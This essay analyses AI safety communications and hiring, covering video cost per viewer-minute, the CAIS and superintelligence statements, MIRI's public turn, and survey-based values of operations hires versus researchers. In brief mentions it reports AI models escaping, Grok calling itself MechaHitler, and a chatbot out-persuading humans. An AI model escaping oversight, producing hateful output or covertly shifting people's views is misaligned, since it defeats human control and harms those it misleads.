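In the longer study, the AI moved attitudes by 12.9 points, against 7.3 for the humans, and 1.9 points remained at the follow-up. An organisation that wants to answer the public's questions one by one could do so far more cheaply with a chatbot than with staff, but it would have to decide whether it wants to be known for using a persuasive AI to warn people about AI.

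### What a viewer-minute costs

The most detailed audience figures are for videos. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch estimated in 2025 how many viewing minutes each channel had produced per dollar. They multiplied a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched. They then weighted the result by how influential the audience was, how well the videos conveyed their message and how much they themselves agreed with it. Costs included the creators' time.

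| Way of buying attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Good AI safety channels, weighted | 150 to 300 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | About 8 |
| A Super Bowl advert, excluding production | About 8, or 24 weighted for its American audience |

The weights account for much of the gap. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times as good as paid promotion. Chen and Abramovitch then gave his audience a weight of 12 because almost everyone they asked thought of him first and a few said he had influenced their careers. That weight would raise his score to about 380. Another creator objected that people in the field remember Miles because he started early.

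The same creator found serious errors in the data. His own short videos had cost $8,000, not $24,000, and had about ten times the estimated viewer-minutes. Correcting both figures raised his score from 18 to 389. Chen and Abramovitch had also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the whole channel's 17 million views, when the podcast itself had about a million. Some podcasts had bought part of their audience through advertising. Mistakes of this size could easily reorder the ranking, but they don't affect the broader point that a good channel reaches people more cheaply than adverts do.

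80,000 Hours has since released figures for two videos by the same team, which are a better guide to what the staff contribute. The first, about a scenario called AI 2027, cost about $160,000 including staff time. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and had cost 11 cents per hour watched. The second, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views, at 39 cents per hour watched. Each took roughly 450 hours of staff time. The first had been out three months longer, but views of both had slowed.

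The team considers the topic a major reason for the difference, since other channels' videos on AI 2027 also did unusually well. It also credits the production and the presenter, and a second video with millions of views suggests that skill contributed. Still, the team greatly underestimated the first video's audience, expecting 15,000 to 50,000 views.

The team said that it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. Its guesses at the value of an hour of viewing ranged from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading its website. Because that range is so wide, the cost per hour of viewing can help the team choose between two videos, but not decide whether to spend money on a video or a researcher.

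### The statements of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists three more of Anthropic's leaders as signatories.

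Trippenbach and colleagues consider this the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to AI risk. Yet they found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low afterwards, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness, measured public awareness of the risk at 7% in early 2023 and 12% in mid-2023. Many more people agreed with the sentence when Rethink Priorities showed it to them in a poll (59% agreed and 26% disagreed), but respondents could agree with it without having heard of it before.

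The statement may have had more influence on governments than on the public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that expert warnings triggered rapid political action, citing the international network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form by May 2024. The dates fit this explanation, but they fit others equally well. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and officials could see for themselves how fast the models were improving. The statement probably made a real contribution by making it easier for ministers to mention extinction without sounding eccentric, but nobody can say how much later the institutes would have come without it.

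The one-sentence statement was deliberately brief, but it didn't ask anyone to do anything in particular, so companies competing to build the technology could sign it. In October 2025 a stronger statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad agreement that it could be done safely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), 15 current staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by that November, but none of those companies' leaders had. Among the eight companies tracked, the only chief executive to sign was the head of the Chinese company z.AI.

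CAIS published its next big statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its safety pledges. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, former AISI chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, two Nobel laureates, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and wants AI development to go faster. Constantin (2026) reported the statement the next day in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

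Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the statement appeared. The sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The statement won attention but didn't visibly affect the sale. It could hardly have stopped a sale one day later, so this doesn't show that it failed. The organisers may have cared more about future employees, customers and lawmakers, and any effect on them would take months to appear.

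The organisers' accounts differ on who was in charge. Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing in CAIS's newsletter, say CAIS led the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS says it "joined" a coalition. Both can be true, but the press release makes the campaign look more spontaneous. Choosing such wording is a typical communications decision, and a journalist who noticed the difference might trust the next release less.

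### MIRI's turn to the public

In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over its own technical research, and set out to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In September 2025 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

Sales show attention, but there is also some evidence on whether the argument persuades people who hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. Respondents were asked to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad if companies carried on largely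 unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The result is decent evidence that an hour of discussion raises curious newcomers' estimates, at least briefly. It can't show whether MIRI was right to move effort out of research, because that depends on what governments do and what the research would have found.

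### Who should speak

The best argument for researchers speaking for themselves comes from cases like Jacob Coxon's. In September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Fortune (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the resignation. The same warning would have carried less weight from a press officer, because people took it seriously for what Coxon had seen and given up. Researchers can also answer follow-up questions, and they notice when a simplification has become false.

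Most researchers aren't resigning from a famous company, though, and have no story that journalists already want. Somebody has to work out who would care about which result, find the right reporter, and warn the researcher which remark will become the headline. Researchers often misjudge what will confuse a stranger, and each interview takes time from research. For the Zurich release, the university wrote the text and the researchers supplied the quotations, which is a reasonable compromise. This works less well when an organisation takes a position, such as calling for a pause, because some of its researchers may disagree and want to say so.

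### Whether simple messages cost credibility

People who defend simple messages argue that a careful paper informs nobody if nobody reads it. They add that a short sentence can still be true, and that hundreds of experts would never have agreed on a long one. In the Engagious sessions, an easily understood story succeeded where a list of authorities failed, which supports this view.

An alarming message can also lose an organisation trust it needs for its other work. In Johanna's experiment, readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, and credibility was correlated with support for regulation. Some people who disagreed with the 2023 sentence objected to its comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and Rethink Priorities warned that such comparisons might provoke a backlash. The people who objected might have supported action on AI if the sentence had left the comparison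 out.

Crude or exaggerated messaging probably harms some organisations more than others. An advocacy group like PauseAI has little to lose if experts find its slogans crude. METR needs AI companies and governments to believe its measurements, so one exaggerated headline could do it lasting harm. This is a reason for research organisations to leave mass persuasion to others, and to judge their own communications staff mainly on their briefings and press work.

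### Whether public campaigns help or polarise

Supporters of public campaigns argue that when voters don't care about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and AI companies can afford more lobbyists than anyone else. They also have some evidence that campaigns needn't divide people by party. Engagious found a script that worked with conservatives and liberals of both sexes. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people moved most after the statement that ran against their initial view of AI, whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, so opinions drew closer together.

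Opponents can reply that the experimental conditions were artificial, since the politician was fictitious and nobody from a rival party answered back. Once a real party adopts AI safety, the other may oppose it, which would seriously harm a cause that needs laws to last through several governments. Statements that weren't pessimistic also made people about three points less willing to sign any petition, so more discussion doesn't always produce more action. Campaigns can also divide allies. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that AI safety advocates were clashing over strategy, and a week later it published its attack on a company where many safety researchers work.

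A related disagreement is about what to campaign on. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people around jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to reduce the larger risks as well. The danger is that voters who are angry about jobs will get only a jobs policy. But Engagious found that participants supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds for voters in general, campaigners could ask for those measures directly and spend less effort convincing people that AI might kill them.

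Much of this argument is about publicity in general, but the risk of polarising people depends on the kind of publicity. There is a good deal of risk in a personal attack on a company and almost none in a briefing for a committee's staff.

### Telling staff apart from events and messages

Concern about AI rose in the US during the summer and autumn of 2026, but the rise had many possible causes, so it is hard to credit to any one campaign. The escaped models, two open letters and nationwide protests against data centres all came in July, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The Philadelphia Inquirer also mentions electricity bills, fears about jobs and the midterm elections. A communications team that started work that June would have seen its audience figures rise even if it had done nothing useful.

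An organisation could measure what communications staff add by testing two versions of the same message. A researcher would write a summary of a finding, a communicator would rewrite it, and a survey firm would show each version to a random half of a sample. The difference between the two groups' responses would be the communicator's contribution. If the rewrite raised support for a policy from 50% to 53%, the survey would need about 4,400 people per version to detect the increase reliably. That is similar in scale to the larger experiments above, so a funder could afford it but a small nonprofit could not. The firm should survey the same people again some months later to see whether the difference lasts.

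Briefing and press work are harder to test, but an organisation that publishes 40 papers a year could pair papers of similar interest and randomly choose one from each pair to get a brief, a press release and calls to journalists. After a year it could compare the two groups by counting requests from officials, citations in government documents and independent news articles. A few papers usually get most of the coverage, so 20 pairs might be too few to give a clear result, and several organisations would do better to pool their results. For a public campaign, staff could start in some states or regions months before others. National events would reach all of them at once, so a change that appeared only where the campaign had begun would be hard to attribute to anything else.

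The most convincing evidence that communications work influenced a decision would be an official's account of which meeting or memo changed their mind and what they would otherwise have done, supported by a draft that changed soon afterwards. Even then, the organisation should ask whether the official would have spoken to the researcher without a communicator's help.

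## Estimates of what one more hire is worth

An organisation that can afford one more salary may have to choose between an operations manager and another researcher. To compare them, it needs to measure both in the same unit. Leaders have tried using dollars of donations, but they could also count years of research.

### What leaders would accept for losing a hire

In its 2017 survey of effective altruism organisations, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would have needed to make up for nobody being able to hire that person for three more years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one.

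The means were much higher than the medians, at $1.2 million for junior hires and $7.6 million for senior hires. Without one outlying answer, the senior mean falls to $3.6 million. Each question got at least 15 answers, so the outlier must have been more than $60 million. 80,000 Hours checked it and concluded that it wasn't an error. The median is a better guide to a typical organisation, though about a third of the junior figures were above $500,000.

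These figures cover every kind of post, because 80,000 Hours asked about a typical hire. Several organisations had recently hired operations staff, so some answers presumably reflected those hires. 80,000 Hours suspected that leaders would value operations staff at least as highly as other hires, and asked two managers to check. Kyle Scott, who hired operations staff at BERI, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI said that an excellent operations hire would be towards the high end of the survey results.

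Scott's figure for a junior hire is barely above the survey median. His figure for a senior hire is five times the median, but he was valuing a good hire, while the survey respondents were valuing a typical one. Both managers also worked closely with operations staff and may have valued them more than other leaders did. Their answers don't show that an operations hire is worth more than a researcher.

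When 80,000 Hours (2018) repeated the survey, leaders again valued a junior hire at several hundred thousand dollars and a senior one at over $1 million. Some readers found this hard to reconcile with how slowly the organisations were hiring and how many qualified applicants they rejected. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* offers several explanations and advises people not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career.

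One explanation is that the leaders were wrong. Most seem to have thought about the question for only a couple of minutes, and losing a colleague is easier to picture than how the team would adjust, what else the money could buy, or what a manager would do with the time now spent supervising that person.

Recent hires can be worth more to an organisation than new ones because it has already found and trained them. Suppose a hiring round takes a month of senior staff time, which the organisation values at $100,000. Someone hired in the last round is then worth $100,000 more than an equally good outside candidate. An organisation could therefore be very keen to keep its staff and still be slow to add more.

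The figures also depend on how easily an organisation can raise money. A leader who can always get another grant won't miss $1 million much, and will give a high figure even for an ordinary employee. This matters more now than in 2017. 80,000 Hours reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risk and related work in the coming years. As money becomes easier to get, the figures rise even if new hires achieve no more than before.

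### Replaceability

Replaceability is how well the employer would have filled the post without this person. If the second choice would have done the job two-thirds as well, the first choice adds a third of the post's value.

80,000 Hours says its 2017 figures already allow for the possibility of hiring a replacement, but Rethink Priorities, which surveyed leaders again in 2024, says they don't. The wording of the 2017 question supports either reading. Leaders had to imagine losing a person rather than a post, so they could assume they would hire someone else, but the question didn't mention a replacement. Some leaders probably allowed for one and others didn't, so nobody can correct the figures afterwards.

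In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked leaders separately about losing their first choice to their second choice and about leaving the post empty.

| Source | What the leader would lose | Junior | Senior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours, 2017, median | A recent hire, for three years | $250,000 | $1.0 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2017, mean | A recent hire, for three years | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
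| Rethink Priorities, 2024, mean | The first choice, with the post left empty | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024, mean | The first choice, with the second choice hired instead | $88,737 | $455,278 |

On average, leaders thought the second choice would provide about two-thirds as much value as the first. The answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions too difficult, so the dollar amounts are not very reliable. The ratio may be more reliable, since the same people answered two similar questions. But these answers also covered posts of every kind.

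How replaceable someone is in a particular post depends on who else applied. If nobody else meets the requirements, as some employers say happens with chiefs of staff, the person hired adds the full value of the job. If 20 applicants could do it about equally well, whoever gets it adds very little. An office manager is therefore usually more replaceable than a chief of staff who has to know the field, even if the office needs both to function.

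The cost of supervision can make small differences between candidates matter a lot. In an example from 80,000 Hours, each hire takes up a tenth of a manager's time, and that tenth is worth $100,000 a year. One candidate would produce $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000. Once the manager's time is subtracted, the first is worth $50,000 and the second $10,000, so the first is worth five times as much while producing only 36% more. A strong operations manager may also need less supervision than a weak one, which would widen the gap.

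80,000 Hours argues that willingness-to-pay figures may even be too low, because the person who would otherwise have taken the job can do something useful elsewhere. This is true if the runner-up takes another job in the field, but not if they go back to consulting.

Leaders in 2024 seem to have assumed that runners-up find useful work. They valued a new person joining the movement at about $2.0 million at junior level and $7.3 million at senior level. If runners-up always find equally useful work, the whole value of each job counts, and these totals equal about seven junior jobs or five senior ones, which is a plausible career. If each job were worth only the difference between the first and second choices, the person would have to hold about 23 junior jobs or 16 senior ones in a lifetime. One reader objected that figures like these make no sense.

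### A cost-effectiveness estimate for operations

In late 2022 an analyst on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to estimate how much good operations management does per dollar, measured as a reduction in existential risk. The result was 7.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars, compared with 3.95 for work on catastrophic risks and the long-term future.

The calculation starts with the average value of the movement's spending. The analyst assumed that spending $1 billion on catastrophic risks reduces existential risk by 1 to 10 basis points, based on bounds that another forum user had proposed. The analyst then valued the other causes relative to this, using insiders' guesses and 27 answers to the 2018 survey. The average, weighted by the movement's spending on each cause since 2020, was 1.55.

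The analyst then multiplied this average by 4.5, an estimate of how many times more value per dollar operations management provides than posts overall at the same organisations. The analyst had asked 75 people at organisations that 80,000 Hours recommends and 259 members of an online forecasting group to estimate this ratio, but received only 11 estimates. The analyst took the median, which limits the effect of extreme answers, and put the 90% range at 1.3 to 13.

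This ratio is the weakest step in the estimate. People who think highly of operations were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also meant different things by "operations", since some organisations include communications and fundraising in it and others only finance and personnel. Only three respondents used the formula the analyst had suggested.

Small changes to the ratio can reverse the ranking. Operations management ranks above work on catastrophic risks only if the ratio is above about 2.5, because the calculation starts from an average that includes lower-rated causes such as global health. Two of the 11 estimates were extreme, with means of 136 and about 1,360. Excluding them lowers the ratio to about 2.9, which puts operations only slightly ahead. At a ratio of 1, operations would rank well below work on catastrophic risks.

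The estimate is divided by cause and does not compare operations with research. Its figure for catastrophic risks includes both researchers and operations staff at organisations that work on those risks.

The ratio surprised the analyst, who had expected organisations to divide their money so that an extra dollar did about as much good in one post as in another. If operations really did 4.5 times as much good per dollar, an organisation should move money into it from other posts until the advantage disappeared. A commenter suggested two reasons why this might not have happened. Operations staff might be badly underpaid for what they achieve, or the posts might be valuable but easy to fill, which would keep pay low and make each dollar look effective even though any one person in the job would add little.

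The second explanation fits payroll and accounts better, and the first fits posts that need knowledge of the field. An employer can't learn much from one ratio that covers both kinds of work. The analyst warned that the results could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which is larger than the gap between the estimates for operations and for work on catastrophic risks.

### Ten researchers and one salary

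Measuring a hire's value in research time avoids putting a dollar value on people. Suppose an organisation has ten researchers who each spend 30% of their time on administration. An operations hire who takes over a third of that work frees up 1.0 researcher-year for research each year. An eleventh researcher with the same administrative load would add only 0.7.

With three researchers, the operations hire would add 0.3 and another researcher would add 0.7, so the researcher is the better hire. With seven researchers, the two hires would add the same amount. For other organisations, the break-even number of researchers is the share of time a new researcher would spend on research, divided by the share of time the operations hire would save each existing researcher.

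The gain stops rising with the size of the team once the operations hire runs out of hours. Taking over ten percentage points of working time, or four hours a week, from each of ten researchers is already a full-time job. The organisation then gets one year of research for one year of operations work, which is a good exchange, but the hire frees no more time than they work. To do as much for each of 20 researchers, they would have to do the administration twice as fast as the researchers would. This is possible for tasks like visa applications, which take a researcher a long time at the first attempt.

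A small team can also hire someone part-time. Three researchers would hand over only 12 hours of work a week between them. A contractor could do that work for three-tenths of a researcher's salary, freeing 0.3 researcher-years, while spending the same money on a part-time researcher would add 0.21.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The gains are in researcher-years per year, for the cost of one researcher, and the break-even sizes are rounded.

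| Change to the example | Operations hire, with ten researchers | Extra researcher | Break-even team size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1.0 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Operations hire costs 30% less than a researcher | 1.4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Operations hire costs 50% more than a researcher | 0.67 | 0.7 | 11 |
| New procedures take four points of each researcher's time | 0.6 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Researchers spend only 5% of their time on administration, and the hire takes over all of it | 0.5 | 0.95 | 19 |

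Whether an operations hire is worthwhile depends a good deal on salary. A junior generalist who handles expenses and travel could justify their salary in quite a small team, but an expensive head of operations has to do more than take over paperwork.

New procedures can cancel the benefit even in a team of ten. If the operations hire introduces approval forms and status meetings that take each researcher more than 72 minutes a week, another researcher would have been the better choice. Some procedures are worth the time because they prevent a lawsuit or a missed payroll, but the organisation should still count that time.

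Operations staff can multiply research output if they permanently remove administrative work. Suppose a hire supports ten researchers and spends half of each week doing their administration by hand, which saves each researcher 5% of their time. The hire spends the other half building systems, and each year's systems permanently save each researcher another 5% from the following year. The gain is 0.5 researcher-years in the first year, 1.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Doing all the administration by hand would gain 1.0 every year, so the total gains are equal after three years, and building systems is ahead from then on.

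Three years is a long time for an organisation that expects AI to transform the world by then, or for a post that people tend to leave after two years. The calculation also assumes that the systems keep working. But if the organisation grows to 20 researchers in the second year, the builder catches up by the end of that year, because the same systems then save time for twice as many people.

These figures all describe the value of the post, which is what the employer needs to know. Someone deciding between two careers also has to allow for replaceability. If the second choice for the operations post would have saved seven points instead of ten, the person who takes it adds 0.3 researcher-years. If the second choice for the research post would have been 90% as good, the researcher who takes it adds only 0.07. These percentages are invented, and the researcher could easily add more than the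 operations hire if the second choice for the operations post were stronger.

### Multiplying good and bad work

An operations hire adds to whatever the organisation is already doing. If half of its research is useless, half of the time saved is wasted, and the gain of 1.0 is worth only 0.5. A new researcher can join the best project and add the full 0.7. The case for hiring operations staff is therefore strongest where most of the research is good, and an organisation with poor research should improve it before expanding it.

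The same reasoning applies to harmful work, which is why people disagree about non-research jobs at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. These companies employ safety researchers, but most of their staff build or sell AI. Suppose 5% of a company's researchers work on safety, and an operations hire who serves everyone equally saves one researcher-year. Safety research gains 0.05 researcher-years and AI development gains 0.95. If development raises risk, the hire reduces risk overall only if a year of safety research lowers it more than 19 times as much as a year of development raises it.

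80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), substantially updated in August 2024, recommends against most of these jobs for similar reasons. It lists operations, HR, communications, fundraising and sales among the roles that mainly make a company more successful and speed up AI development, and advises people to avoid them unless they have great confidence in the company's leadership. But 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations job helping a safety team work with the rest of the company would often be useful.

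More people have argued for leaving since then. In September 2026, Benton (2026) explained a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* by arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If so, even a company with good intentions can't be relied on to use its extra capacity well. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging people who prioritise safety to leave these companies. Bengio (2026) admitted to playing down colleagues' warnings for years so he could keep doing work he loved. Staff in other roles could play down warnings for the same reason, especially when their pay depends on staying.

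Others argue that a responsible frontier company can set safety standards, test dangerous systems and warn the world about what it finds. Anyone who believes this of their employer has a reason to help the whole company, including its payroll and press office. A company can also be worth joining for one particular job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, Carlsmith announced a move from grantmaking to helping design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Carlsmith thought this might be the most useful work available, while still supporting limits on AI development. That argument depends on direct influence on the model, which few people in finance or recruiting have.

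Insiders may also be able to change a company's behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that staff at frontier companies, including those in operations, have rare influence which may soon disappear. For example, it says OpenAI made commitments about its political activities after current employees raised concerns. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. People can also have influence by leaving. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation, helped by company chief executives who called for a slowdown. An office manager who resigned would probably get much less attention, and one who stayed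 would have less say over safety decisions than a senior researcher.

80,000 Hours thinks it is a weak excuse for taking a job at an AI company to say that somebody else would do it anyway. This is partly because the person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. It also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, although it relied on the idea when it defended its 2017 figures. Any discount for replaceability should apply to good as well as harm, so someone who says that a recruiter at an AI company does little harm because another recruiter would have taken the job should also accept that an easily replaced recruiter at a safety nonprofit does little good.

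A better reason to take such a job is to learn how to run a fast-growing organisation, since AI risk nonprofits say they need people with that experience. This works only if the person later joins one of them. AI companies often structure pay to reward people for staying, so anyone with this plan should decide in advance when to leave and avoid becoming dependent on the salary.
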